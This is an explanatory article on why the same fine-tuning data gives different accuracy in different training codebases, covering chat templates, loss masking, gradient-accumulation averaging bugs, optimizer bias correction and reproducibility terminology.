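# Why the same fine-tuning data can give different accuracy in different training codebases

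## Fine-tuning, training codebases and what it means to reproduce a result

*Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) reported that a language model trained on EntiGraph, a large collection of machine-written text, answered 56.22% of a set of reading questions correctly. *SPA* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) repeated the training on the same text and measured 54.50% with the original team's code and 55.64% with its own.

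The text, the starting model and the questions were the same each time. There are 4,609 questions, so the highest and lowest scores are about 79 answers apart. That gap matters because researchers in this area often rank methods by a point or less, and the method that Tang and colleagues propose beats the published EntiGraph score by 0.81 points. The original code also gave a score further from the published number than the outsiders' code did, which is odd because one would expect a result to hold best in the software that produced it.

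Explaining such gaps takes some knowledge of what happens between a data file and a score.

### Fine-tuning and its relatives

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Its weights are billions of adjustable numbers, whose values are set by training on text in a stage called pretraining. The best open models of 2024 were pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. The result of pretraining is called a base model.

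Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the dataset consists of prompts paired with responses for the model to imitate, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict every token in plain documents, usually to add knowledge. People often call both fine-tuning.

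EntiGraph uses continued pretraining on synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote. Yang and colleagues started from 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. That is too little to train on directly, because a model retains a fact only after training on hundreds or thousands of varied phrasings of it. So they had GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and concepts in each document, then write about how each pair and triplet relate. This produced 455 million tokens, roughly 350 times the original. They trained Llama 3 8B, a base model with 8 billion weights, on the result and tested it on multiple-choice questions about the documents without including the documents in the prompt. Tang and colleagues measured the same model's accuracy at 39.27% without training on this material. SPA, the rival dataset, was made by a simpler procedure in which a model rewrites each document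 according to seven fixed prompts, such as listing the key concepts or explaining the text like a teacher.

### One training step

A training codebase, or framework, is the software that turns data and settings into updated model weights. Its core is a loop that repeats thousands of times.

The loop starts from text, which a tokenizer cuts into tokens, replacing each one with an integer. The tokenizer is a fixed procedure that ships with the model. For conversational data, the codebase first inserts a chat template, a set of markers that show where one speaker stops and the next begins. It shortens or splits sequences that exceed a maximum length. It either pads short sequences with filler tokens to make a group of sequences equally long, or packs several short sequences into one long one.

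In the forward pass the model computes, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how far these predictions fell short. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* gives for a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and weights $\theta$ as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this sum, and one it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. A loss mask excludes tokens that should not count. These always include padding and, in SFT, usually the prompt, since the aim is to imitate the response.

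The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Large batches of examples give steadier gradients but do not fit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). Codebases therefore use gradient accumulation, which splits a batch into micro-batches (the examples one device processes at a time) and sums the gradients over several of them before updating any weights. In the example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a device processes 4 micro-batches of 8 sequences each, and the update is meant to equal the one from a single batch of 32.

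Whether gradient accumulation is equivalent to training on one large batch depends on how the loss is averaged. The token mean adds up the loss over all trained tokens in the batch and divides by their number. The mean of means averages the loss within each micro-batch and then averages those results, so a token in a short micro-batch counts more than a token in a long one. The two agree only if every micro-batch has the same number of trained tokens. Hugging Face's general training loop divides by the token count when the loss function accepts that count, and otherwise by the number of accumulation steps.

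The weights change only in the next step, the optimizer step. The simplest optimizer multiplies each weight's gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. Nearly everyone uses the Adam optimizer or its variant AdamW instead. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so the step size differs from weight to weight. Two constants, β₁ and β₂, set how quickly old gradients fade from these averages. Many recipes add gradient clipping, which scales the gradients down when their overall size exceeds a set limit, and weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly toward zero. The codebase then clears the gradients and the loop begins again.

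During warmup, the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak, then falls along some curve. Tang and colleagues used a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁵, a warmup over the first 3% of steps and a linear decline, with 64 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens per batch and two passes (epochs) over the data. If every sequence were full, two passes over 455 million tokens would take about 6,900 optimizer steps, with the peak near step 208. If the sequences were not full, there would be more steps and the peak would come later, even with the same learning-rate settings.

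### The layers of software

Few teams write this loop from scratch. They choose a user-facing library, which in turn calls other libraries. TRL is made by Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of models. *LLAMAFACTORY* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaMA-Factory as a library that lets people fine-tune more than a hundred models from a web page without writing code. OpenRLHF and verl are mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs, but both include a program for SFT.

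These codebases are built on libraries that hold the models and spread the work over many GPUs. Transformers, also from Hugging Face, contains the code for most open model architectures and a general training loop called the Trainer. DeepSpeed and PyTorch FSDP reduce the memory each GPU needs. Zheng and colleagues say mixed-precision training (most arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, with a 32-bit copy of the weights) takes 18 bytes of memory per weight. An 8-billion-weight model therefore needs 144 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. DeepSpeed and FSDP split the weights, gradients and optimizer averages among several GPUs, and can keep some of them in the computer's ordinary memory (CPU offloading). All of these libraries run on PyTorch, a general library for numerical work.

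The lowest level of the software consists of GPU routines, or kernels, which carry out the multiplications. Users can choose some of them. For attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* and verl's *Config Explanation* both list a plain implementation and FlashAttention, a faster one that computes the same formula in a different order.

These stacks overlap a good deal. TRL's SFT program wraps the Transformers Trainer, which LLaMA-Factory also uses for SFT, so a team that trains in TRL and checks its result in LLaMA-Factory has largely run the same loop twice. OpenRLHF has its own loop but relies on DeepSpeed. The verl library runs on FSDP or Megatron, another distributed-training library, but it loads models in Hugging Face's format and, like TRL and OpenRLHF, offers the Liger kernels. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods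 for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that a single DeepSpeed bug affected TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory but not verl. Anyone who calls two codebases independent therefore has to say down to which layer.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results someone has checked. It defines the types of check by whether the same team does the work and whether the experimental setup stays the same.

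Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result again with the same setup; *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reprints the definition. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) gives the current definitions of reproducibility and replicability. Reproducibility means that a different team gets the result with the same setup, which in computational work means using the original authors' artifacts (their code and data). Replicability means that a different team gets the result with a different setup, using artifacts "which they develop completely independently".

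Each definition also requires the measurement to agree "with stated precision", which is the hard part for fine-tuning. A score of 54.50% reproduces one of 56.22% if the stated precision is two points, but not if it is half a point. To state a precision honestly, a team has to know its run-to-run variance, which is the spread of scores when it runs the same code and data again on another machine or with another seed (the starting value for the random numbers that decide, among other things, the order of the examples).

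By these definitions, Tang and colleagues attempted a reproduction when they reran the EntiGraph code. Their run on EntiGraph data in their own codebase is harder to classify, because the training software was different but the data was the original authors' artifact. A full replication would have involved generating a new synthetic corpus from the 265 books with newly written code. It is more exact to call their run a cross-framework replication test, in which the same data is used for training in an independently written codebase and the results are compared.

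Training on two datasets in each of two codebases can separate the effect of the data from the effect of the codebase. The data effect is the change in score when only the dataset changes, and the codebase effect is the change when only the codebase changes. The two interact if the size of one depends on the other, for instance if one dataset scores three points higher than the other in one codebase but the two score the same in the second.

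Older papers need careful reading because until 2020 ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. It swapped them on the advice of the National Information Standards Organization, to match other sciences, but left earlier badges unchanged. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) traces the earlier wording to metrology, the science of measurement, where a "reproducibility condition" involves different places, operators and instruments. Some authors prefer that sense. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Chris Drummond's version of it, "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them", and *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) still defines the words this way. Within machine learning, *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) finds authors using the same terms for distinct concepts. If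 a paper says that its authors "replicated" a baseline, readers therefore can't tell from that word alone whether they ran the original code or wrote their own.

### How little "the same data" fixes

A training run depends on a data file, a base model and a recipe. The recipe is everything else that determines the run (its settings, defaults and code), and papers usually describe only part of it. Tang and colleagues' appendix on the EntiGraph comparison is a fair example, though it is more careful than many. The table compares the appendix's values with the defaults in current libraries. Those defaults come from the documentation already named and, for the Allen Institute for AI's Open Instruct codebase, from Ai2's *Supervised finetuning (SFT)*.

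| Setting | Value in the appendix | Defaults in current libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | TRL and Open Instruct 2 × 10⁻⁵; verl 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Warmup | 3% of steps | TRL none; OpenRLHF and Open Instruct 3%; verl 10% |
| Decline after the peak | straight line | TRL and Open Instruct straight line; OpenRLHF and verl cosine curve |
| Epochs | 2 | TRL 3; Open Instruct 2 |
| Batch size | 64 | TRL and Open Instruct 8 per GPU |
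| Maximum sequence length | 2,048 tokens | TRL 1,024 |
| Weight decay | 0 | TRL 0; verl 0.01 |
| Adam's β₁ and β₂ | no value | TRL 0.9 and 0.999; OpenRLHF 0.9 and 0.95 |
| Gradient clipping | no value | TRL and verl 1.0 |
| Number format of the weights | no value | TRL and verl 32-bit; OpenRLHF 16-bit |
| Packing of short sequences | no value | TRL off; LLaMA-Factory on for pretraining |
| Random seed | no value | TRL and OpenRLHF 42 |

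A second team would copy the upper rows. For the lower rows, it would use whatever its library supplies without noticing, and could then report in good faith that it had used "the same hyperparameters" (the settings a user chooses before training). Some of the lower rows probably matter very little, but nobody can tell which from the paper. How the loss is averaged can matter, and in most libraries it is written into the code rather than offered as a setting.

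Publishing the code helps, and Tang and colleagues did publish theirs. But code determines a default only if the version of every library it depends on is also known. Since version 5, Transformers has taken the number format of a model's weights from the model's configuration file. TRL, which wraps Transformers and comes from the same company, loads them as 32-bit numbers unless the user specifies another format. Two scripts that name the same model and the same data file can therefore start training with weights in different number formats.

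## How the same file becomes different training examples and a different loss

Suppose one line of a fine-tuning file holds the prompt "What is 17 times 6?" and the response "17 times 6 is 102." Before a model can train on it, the codebase turns the two strings into a row of integers and marks which integers count in the loss. It then averages the losses from many rows into one number. Codebases differ in how they do each of these steps, but the differences rarely crash a run or stop its loss from going down.

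### From text to tokens

The training code applies the chat template first. Besides its markers, the template may add a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation. Templates can differ by as little as a newline. While developing Tülu 3, its family of openly documented fine-tuned models, Ai2 trained Llama 3.0 on one early data mixture with five different templates. The average score was 51.6 with Llama 3's own template and between 52.6 and 53.0 with the other four. Five runs of the final 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 model with different seeds scored within 0.3 points of each other, so the lower score with Llama 3's template is probably a real effect, while the order of the other four may be due to chance.

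Templates can also drop text. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (Kishnani, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes moving a recipe for Google's Gemma 4 31B model from GPUs to TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The GPU recipe supplied a system prompt, but the Gemma template silently dropped it, so it never reached the model. To match, the TPU version had to leave the system prompt out. Someone who copied the recipe's settings without checking the tokens would have included it.

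Many models also expect a special token at the beginning of every sequence. The template may already contain this token, and the tokenizer may add it again when it converts the text to integers. In *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* (2024), Daniel Han, a developer of the fine-tuning library Unsloth, reports this problem for Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. Han says accuracy falls when a model trains on sequences that start with two of these tokens but gets only one in use. Printing the templated prompt may not reveal the error, because the tokenizer adds the second token afterwards.

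Han's talk also covers the base version of Llama 3, whose pretraining never used some of the template's markers. The embeddings of those markers (the vectors that represent them inside the model) are therefore untrained, and some are zero. Fine-tuning with these markers can produce gradients that are not valid numbers. Unsloth replaces each untrained embedding with the average of the trained ones before training starts. A codebase without this repair keeps the original values, so two teams that name the same base model may start from slightly different weights.

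The length limit can also change the training examples. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence. That is harmless for a one-line multiplication but not for the mathematics dataset that Limozin and colleagues used, whose responses are chains of reasoning up to 8,192 tokens long. An 8,000-token response would lose about seven-eighths of its tokens, including the final answer and the end-of-sequence token. Kishnani and colleagues instead dropped every example longer than 3,072 tokens, so that the model would not train on partial programs. This removed only 37 of 10,000 examples. Dropping long examples also biases the data, since long solutions probably belong to hard problems, but every remaining example is complete.

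Packing, which combines several examples into one training sequence, is another source of variation. Hugging Face's documentation for TRL lists three strategies. The default fits whole examples together and truncates any that are too long. The second does the same but splits the long examples and keeps the pieces. The third joins all the examples end to end and cuts wherever a sequence fills up, so "What is 17 times 6?" may end one sequence and its answer begin the next. Codebases can also differ in whether attention crosses the boundary between packed examples. If it does, the model learns to predict "102" with an unrelated example in its context.

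Packing also changes the number of optimizer steps. At a batch size of 8, one pass over 10,000 examples of 256 tokens takes 1,250 steps without packing. Packing four examples into each 1,024-token sequence reduces this to 313 steps, but a team would report a batch size of 8 and one epoch either way.

### Which tokens count

The usual SFT loss mask excludes the prompt. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) generalizes this by giving prompt tokens a weight $\lambda_p$ and response tokens a weight $\lambda_r$. The usual mask is then $(\lambda_p, \lambda_r) = (0, 1)$, and training on the whole sequence is $(1, 1)$. The paper argues for other values, on the grounds that ignoring prompts may leave a model worse at understanding unfamiliar ones, while full weight on responses may make it overfit to common response patterns.

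The format of the file often determines which tokens count toward the loss. If a dataset has separate fields for prompt and completion, TRL computes the loss on the completion only. If the same conversation is stored as a list of messages, TRL computes the loss on everything, including the prompt, unless the user turns on a setting that restricts it to the assistant's replies. Converting a dataset from one format to the other can therefore change what the model learns, even if the text stays the same.

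The mask can also exclude a token that should count toward the loss. Each response ends with an end-of-sequence token, which teaches the model to stop. Many people reuse this token as padding, and TRL does so when the tokenizer has no padding token. This is safe if the code masks padding by position. But if the code masks every token with the padding token's ID, it also masks the real end-of-sequence token, and the model never learns to stop. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports this bug in TRL's SFT program, which TRL's developers have since fixed. Models trained with the bug generated text without end. Han found that Phi-3 also used the same token for both purposes, and Unsloth fixes this by using a separate padding token.

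The mask determines which losses are averaged, and therefore what the reported loss measures. Kishnani and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B once on TPUs and once on GPUs, using 10,000 descriptions of circuits paired with code in Verilog, a hardware description language. They report that both runs had identical hyperparameters. The final training loss was 0.072 on TPUs and 2.258 on GPUs, about 31 times as high.

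They attribute the difference in loss to the mask. The TPU recipe computed the loss only on the answer, about 15% of the tokens, while the GPU recipe computed it on the whole sequence. This is arithmetically possible, because if the GPU-trained model also had a loss of 0.072 on the answers, an average loss of about 2.64 on the remaining tokens would give 2.258 overall. However, they also describe the GPU recipe's data pipeline as using a Hugging Face component that masks everything except the completion, which contradicts this explanation.

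Whichever account is right, the model with the far higher loss was more accurate. On 156 Verilog problems, the GPU-trained model was right on the first attempt 69.7% of the time and the TPU-trained model 64.1%. Kishnani and colleagues attribute this gap to sampling variation in one place and to the different training objectives in another. The recipes also differed in gradient clipping, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap.

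### Averaging the losses

After masking, the codebase has one loss for each trained token, spread over several micro-batches. Suppose there are $K$ micro-batches, and the losses of the $n_k$ trained tokens in micro-batch $k$ add up to $S_k$. The token mean and the mean of means are then

$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k}, \qquad L_{\text{means}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{S_k}{n_k}.$$

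Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens, each with a loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens, each with a loss of 1.0. The mean over all tokens is (20 + 90) / 100 = 1.1. The mean of the two micro-batch means is (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5.

The token weights in the loss also apply to the gradient, which is used to update the model. Under the token mean, every token has a weight of 1/100. Under the mean of means, each token has a weight of 1/20 in the short micro-batch and 1/180 in the long one, so a token in the short micro-batch counts nine times as much.

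The mean of means in SFT software comes from pretraining. Limozin and colleagues explain that pretraining codebases pack text so that all the $n_k$ are equal, which makes the two formulas agree. In SFT, prompts and responses vary in length, so the counts differ at almost every step. The formulas agree again in continued pretraining on documents like EntiGraph's, if the codebase packs them into full sequences.

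The same thing happens across devices. Hugging Face's *DDP* describes a common arrangement in which each GPU has its own copy of the model, computes gradients on its share of the data, and averages them with those of the other GPUs before the optimizer step. If each GPU has already divided its loss by its own token count, the result is another mean of means. With the 10-token micro-batch on one GPU and the 90-token micro-batch on another, the loss is 1.5 even without gradient accumulation. Moving a run from one GPU to eight can therefore change how much each example weighs, even at the same total batch size.

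### Reports and repairs

This fault was publicly known for years before the main libraries dealt with it. *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2024) credits a researcher named Zhaofeng with first reporting it in 2021.

Another early report is the GitHub issue *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used if gradient accumulation*, which a user filed about Transformers. The user considered two samples of 11 and 101 tokens. The first token of each has nothing before it to predict it from, which leaves 10 and 100 tokens to train on. With one sample per micro-batch, each token of the shorter sample therefore produced a gradient ten times too large relative to the other's. The maintainers agreed with the description but declined to change the library. Each model's own code computed the loss from one micro-batch at a time, so a correction would have broken too much existing code, and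 one maintainer did not expect it to make much difference. Another pointed out that automated tests already checked that splitting a batch gave the same result, but such a test passes despite this error if all its examples have the same length. The issue eventually went stale.

Limozin and colleagues later found that the effect lowered accuracy in OpenRLHF by less than a point on average, so the maintainer's guess about its size was plausible. But a one-point difference is enough to change how methods rank, and the size of the effect depends on how unequal the lengths are.

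In October 2024 Benjamin Marie rediscovered the problem, and the Hans looked for its cause. They kept the total batch at 16 sequences and varied the split, from one micro-batch of 16 to sixteen micro-batches of one. More accumulation steps always gave a higher training loss. Other researchers had already seen the same effect when accumulating gradients in 32-bit numbers, which was evidence against the popular theory that rounding errors in the running sum caused it. When the Hans removed the division and trained on the plain sum of the token losses, the loss curves for every split coincided, so the fault was in the denominator.

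They also trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, and measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between its weights and those from the unsplit run. Faulty accumulation gave distances from 0.0196 to 0.0286, growing with the number of steps. They attributed a distance of 0.0068 to floating-point error alone. The fault therefore changed the weights more than rounding did, but we can't tell from these distances how much worse the model became, because a distance between weights has no fixed relation to the number of wrong answers. Six days after the original post, Daniel Han, posting on Reddit as danielhanchen (2024), added that LoRA training on Wikipedia text had suffered a significant penalty and that the problem was "much worse than I first anticipated".

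Hugging Face fixed its trainers within two days of the Hans' post. The trainer now divides the loss by the number of trained tokens in all the micro-batches before an update. This fixed gradient accumulation on one GPU but not the averaging between GPUs, as sbwww pointed out soon afterwards in *Add DDP token averaging for equivalent non-parallel training similar to #34191*. The fix for that was to add up the token counts from all GPUs as well.

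*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* describes the bug as having "a long history of being patched and then appearing again", and notes a related error in Transformers that made the reported size of the gradient grow with the number of accumulation steps. In May 2026, the Transformers change *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected the count itself, which had included the first position of every sequence although the model makes no prediction for it. For an 11-token sequence with no tokens masked, this had made the denominator 10% too large. This error was milder because it scaled the loss on every token in a batch by the same factor, and it did not occur when the mask already covered the first token of each sequence.

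A development version of Transformers 5.13 still had a worse error in the branch of its code that handles label smoothing, a variant of the loss that spreads a little of the target probability over all tokens. The 2024 fix had not covered that branch. When a user split a batch of eight into eight micro-batches, the gradients were about nine times larger than those of the unsplit batch.

Developers also keep reintroducing the fault in new software. In January 2026, justinvyu (2026) removed a "mean of means" bias from SkyRL, a reinforcement-learning library. In the example given with that change, 100 tokens have an average loss of 0.5 and 900 have an average of 0.3. The old code gave 0.4, but the correct average loss per token is 0.32.

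### Is the faulty loss always higher?

Faulty accumulation can give a lower loss than training on the full batch. The Hans' post includes a proof that it "will always have a higher loss", which was true in all their experiments but is false in general. If we swap the losses in the worked example, so that the 10 tokens have a loss of 1.0 each and the 90 tokens 2.0 each, the token mean is (10 + 180) / 100 = 1.9, while the mean of means, which faulty accumulation computes, is still 1.5.

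The proof does not cover this case because it takes four examples in two micro-batches and replaces each example's summed loss with the same average value. The conclusion follows from that substitution, but the substitution assumes that a 90-token response has the same total loss as a 10-token response, and so one-ninth of the loss per token.

A more general relation is easy to derive. Write $m_k = S_k / n_k$ for the average loss in micro-batch $k$, and $\bar n$ for the average number of trained tokens. Then

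$$L_{\text{means}} - L_{\text{token}} = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n, m)}{\bar n}.$$

When longer micro-batches tend to have a lower loss per token, the covariance is negative and the faulty loss is too high. The covariance is positive and the faulty loss too low when longer micro-batches tend to have a higher loss per token. In the original example, the covariance is −20 and $\bar n$ is 50, which gives the difference of 0.4.

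Long texts are often easier to predict per token because the model has more context as it goes on. This probably explains why the Hans never saw an exception. A dataset that mixes stock one-line replies with long technical derivations could easily show the opposite.

Comparing loss curves can miss the bug. If every micro-batch has the same average loss, the covariance in the formula is zero and the two curves agree. But with micro-batches of 10 and 90 tokens, each token in the shorter one still counts nine times as much toward the gradient as a token in the longer one. Comparing gradients or weights with those from an unsplit batch is a better test.

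### Tülu 3 and the summed loss

Early in the work on Tülu 3, Ai2's developers noticed that SFT models from Open Instruct, their GPU codebase, scored differently from models they had trained in other setups, such as on TPUs. They traced most of the gap to the way Transformers averaged the loss across micro-batches and devices. The difference in scores was the only sign of the problem, as no error message had indicated it.

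They fixed this by summing the token losses instead of averaging them. Each token then contributes only its own loss, so how the software splits the batch among micro-batches or GPUs doesn't matter, as long as it adds the gradients and doesn't average them.

This changes the scale of the loss, so the learning rate has to be tuned again. To do this, Ai2 trained Llama 3.0 on the data mixture from the previous Tülu generation, varying the loss type, the learning rate and the number of epochs. A summed loss with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best, and training for more than two epochs brought no further gain. The final 8-billion-weight model used these settings, and the 70-billion-weight model used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Weighting every token equally also generally gave better scores on Ai2's early mixtures, but each kind of loss has its own best learning rate, so such a comparison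 is reliable only if the rate was tuned well for each loss.

A summed loss weights tokens equally across all batches, while a per-batch token mean weights them equally only within a batch. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of language models for speech, points out that the token mean gives each token a weight of one over the number of tokens in its batch. A token in a batch of 5,000 therefore weighs twice as much as one in a batch of 10,000. To test whether this matters, the study divides every batch's summed loss by the same constant, which gives the same relative weights as a sum. It also cautions that these weights do not translate directly into the size of the updates, because AdamW rescales gradients by their recent history.

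*Fixing It in Post* (2025), which used Open Instruct to compare fine-tuning datasets, gives another reason for summing the loss, which is that it makes training more stable by avoiding fluctuations in the scale of the loss. This seems doubtful as stated, because a sum rises and falls with the number of tokens in the batch, while the weight of each token stays constant. For anyone trying to reproduce an Ai2 model, the published learning rate applies to a summed loss, and the same value may be a poor choice in a codebase that averages the loss.

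### Equal tokens or equal examples

Gradient accumulation is supposed to match training on an unsplit batch, which weights all tokens equally, as the fix does. Daniel Han made this argument in the forum thread that NHacker Next's *Bugs in LLM Training* reproduces, where one commenter had called the mean of means "a feature, not a bug" because it gives every example equal weight. Another commenter objected that training with the token mean maximizes the probability of the data, while the mean of means raises the probabilities of some texts to a power above one and of others to a power below one, for no good reason. In the worked example, those powers are 5 for the short micro-batch and 5/9 for the long one.

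Han showed that the old code didn't do what it was supposed to do, but not that equal weight per token is the better aim, and there is some evidence against it from reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that with equal weight per token, long responses dominate the batch, which can push a model toward longer responses whether or not they are correct. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compared equal weight per token with equal weight per response on Qwen3-8B. Equal weight per token gave better accuracy and steadier training when starting from the base model, but equal weight per response did better on most datasets when starting from the instruction-tuned version. These results may not carry over to SFT, where the responses are fixed, because in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own responses, whose length can drift during training.

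Equal weight per example also depends on what counts as an example. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes three attempts at a task, which the software has split into two, three and one training samples respectively. If every sample has equal weight, the attempt split into three gets half of the total weight, although it contains only 90 of the 280 tokens and the splits may result only from an accident of tokenization. According to the paper, the token mean is acceptable, but it is better to pool the tokens of each attempt and then give each attempt equal weight. This is a version of equal weight per example in which an example is a whole attempt.

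The mean of means gives examples equal weight only if each micro-batch holds one example. For instance, if four responses with 10, 90, 50 and 50 trained tokens are split in order into two micro-batches of two, the first response gets 5% of the total weight and the second gets 45%.

| How the codebase averages | Share of the 10-token response | Share of the 90-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Token mean, however the batch is split | 5% | 45% |
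| Mean of means, one response per micro-batch | 25% | 25% |
| Mean of means, pairs of 10 + 90 and 50 + 50 | 5% | 45% |
| Mean of means, pairs of 10 + 50 and 90 + 50 | 8% | 32% |

With two responses per micro-batch, the weight of each depends on which other response the shuffling put beside it, which nobody would choose as an objective. A team that wants equal weight per example can average the loss within each response, add up these averages, and divide by the number of responses in the whole batch. This gives the same answer on any number of GPUs. Equal weighting is a legitimate goal, but it only justifies the old behaviour at a micro-batch size of one, because the old code did not weight examples equally at larger sizes.

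By 2026 most of the large libraries used the token mean by default for SFT. TRL computes it across all micro-batches and devices. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* states an explicit design goal that a batch should give the same loss whether or not it is split. Fireworks AI, which sells training as a service, divides by the number of trained tokens unless the user chooses another rule, such as dividing by the number of sequences. The verl developers corrected their SFT loss in November 2025. According to Limozin and colleagues, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory still computed the mean of means in April 2026.

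## Optimizer details, learning rate and warmup

Two codebases that compute the same loss on the same tokens also compute the same gradient, apart from rounding. They can still change the weights by different amounts, because the size of each update depends on the optimizer's constants, the learning rate at that step and the number of steps in the run.

### The Adam update

At step $t$, Adam takes the gradient $g_t$ and, for each weight $\theta$ separately, updates its running averages of the gradients and of their squares:

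$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1}.$$

It then rescales both averages and changes the weight:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right).$$

The learning rate at step $t$ is $\eta_t$. The constant $\varepsilon$, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. The last term, with the constant $\lambda$, is weight decay in the form AdamW uses.

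Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ cancels the scale of the gradient. If every gradient in a run were ten times larger, $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ would both be ten times larger and the update would stay the same. A weight moves by about $\eta_t$ at every step if its gradient keeps the same sign and size, and by less if its gradient keeps changing sign. Adam's learning rate is therefore roughly the most a weight moves in one step.

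The divisions that produce $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are the bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. With the usual constants, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first step gives $m_1 = 0.1\,g_1$ and $v_1 = 0.001\,g_1^2$. Dividing by $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ restores $g_1$ and $g_1^2$. At later steps the correction is exact only if the gradient's average value stays the same. *Simplifying Adam* (Laing and Orvieto, 2025) points out that a constant average is unlikely early in training, when the model changes quickly.

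### What happens without the correction

An optimizer that leaves out the correction uses $m_t$ and $v_t$ as they are. If we ignore $\varepsilon$ and weight decay, its step differs from the corrected one by the factor

$$r(t) = \frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}.$$

At step 1, the numerator of the update is 10 times too small and the denominator is about 32 times too small, so the step is 3.2 times too large. The error then grows, because $m_t$ catches up within a few dozen steps while $v_t$ takes thousands. It peaks at step 12, when the step is 6.6 times too large, and at step 1,000 the step is still 1.26 times too large.

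The table gives this factor for two values of $\beta_2$, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$. The last two columns show the size of the uncorrected steps for $\beta_2 = 0.999$, relative to a corrected step at the peak learning rate. In these columns, the learning rate rises linearly during warmup and then stays at its peak.

| Step | Error factor, β₂ = 0.999 | Error factor, β₂ = 0.95 | Step size after a 10-step warmup | Step size with a 1,000-step warmup |
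|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.003 |
| 12 | 6.57 | 1.06 | 6.57 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 1.00 | 3.24 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 3,000 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

A long warmup hides the missing correction, so a team that tuned its recipe with one would have no reason to suspect its optimizer. With 1,000 steps of warmup, the update at step 12 is 6.6 times too large, but the learning rate is so low that the update is still only 8% of the size of a correct one at the peak rate. By the time the learning rate peaks, updates are 26% too large.

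Suppose a second team uses the same optimizer and learning rate but leaves out the warmup, perhaps because the paper did not mention it. Its first update is 3.2 times larger than the learning rate implies, and its twelfth is 6.6 times larger. The model may never recover, even though both teams would report the same learning rate.

Copying the warmup as a percentage does not help if the second run is short. A 10% warmup lasts 1,000 steps in a 10,000-step run but only 10 steps in a 100-step run, where it ends when the error is near its maximum.

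The effect of leaving out bias correction also depends on $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. With OpenRLHF's defaults of 0.9 and 0.95, it would make the first step too small and later ones at most 10% too large. When $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal, uncorrected steps are always smaller than corrected ones, which acts like a short extra warmup.

### BERTAdam

The code that Google released in 2018 for its language model BERT used a version of Adam, later known as BERTAdam, without the bias correction. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, found that the omission had spread to at least six other libraries, including Transformers and AllenNLP. Transformers switched its default to the corrected version on 11 July 2019, so the same script could use a different optimizer before and after that date.

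Researchers had known since BERT's release that fine-tuning its large version on small datasets was unreliable. The model performed well with some random seeds and learned nothing with others, so they usually trained it many times and kept the best run.

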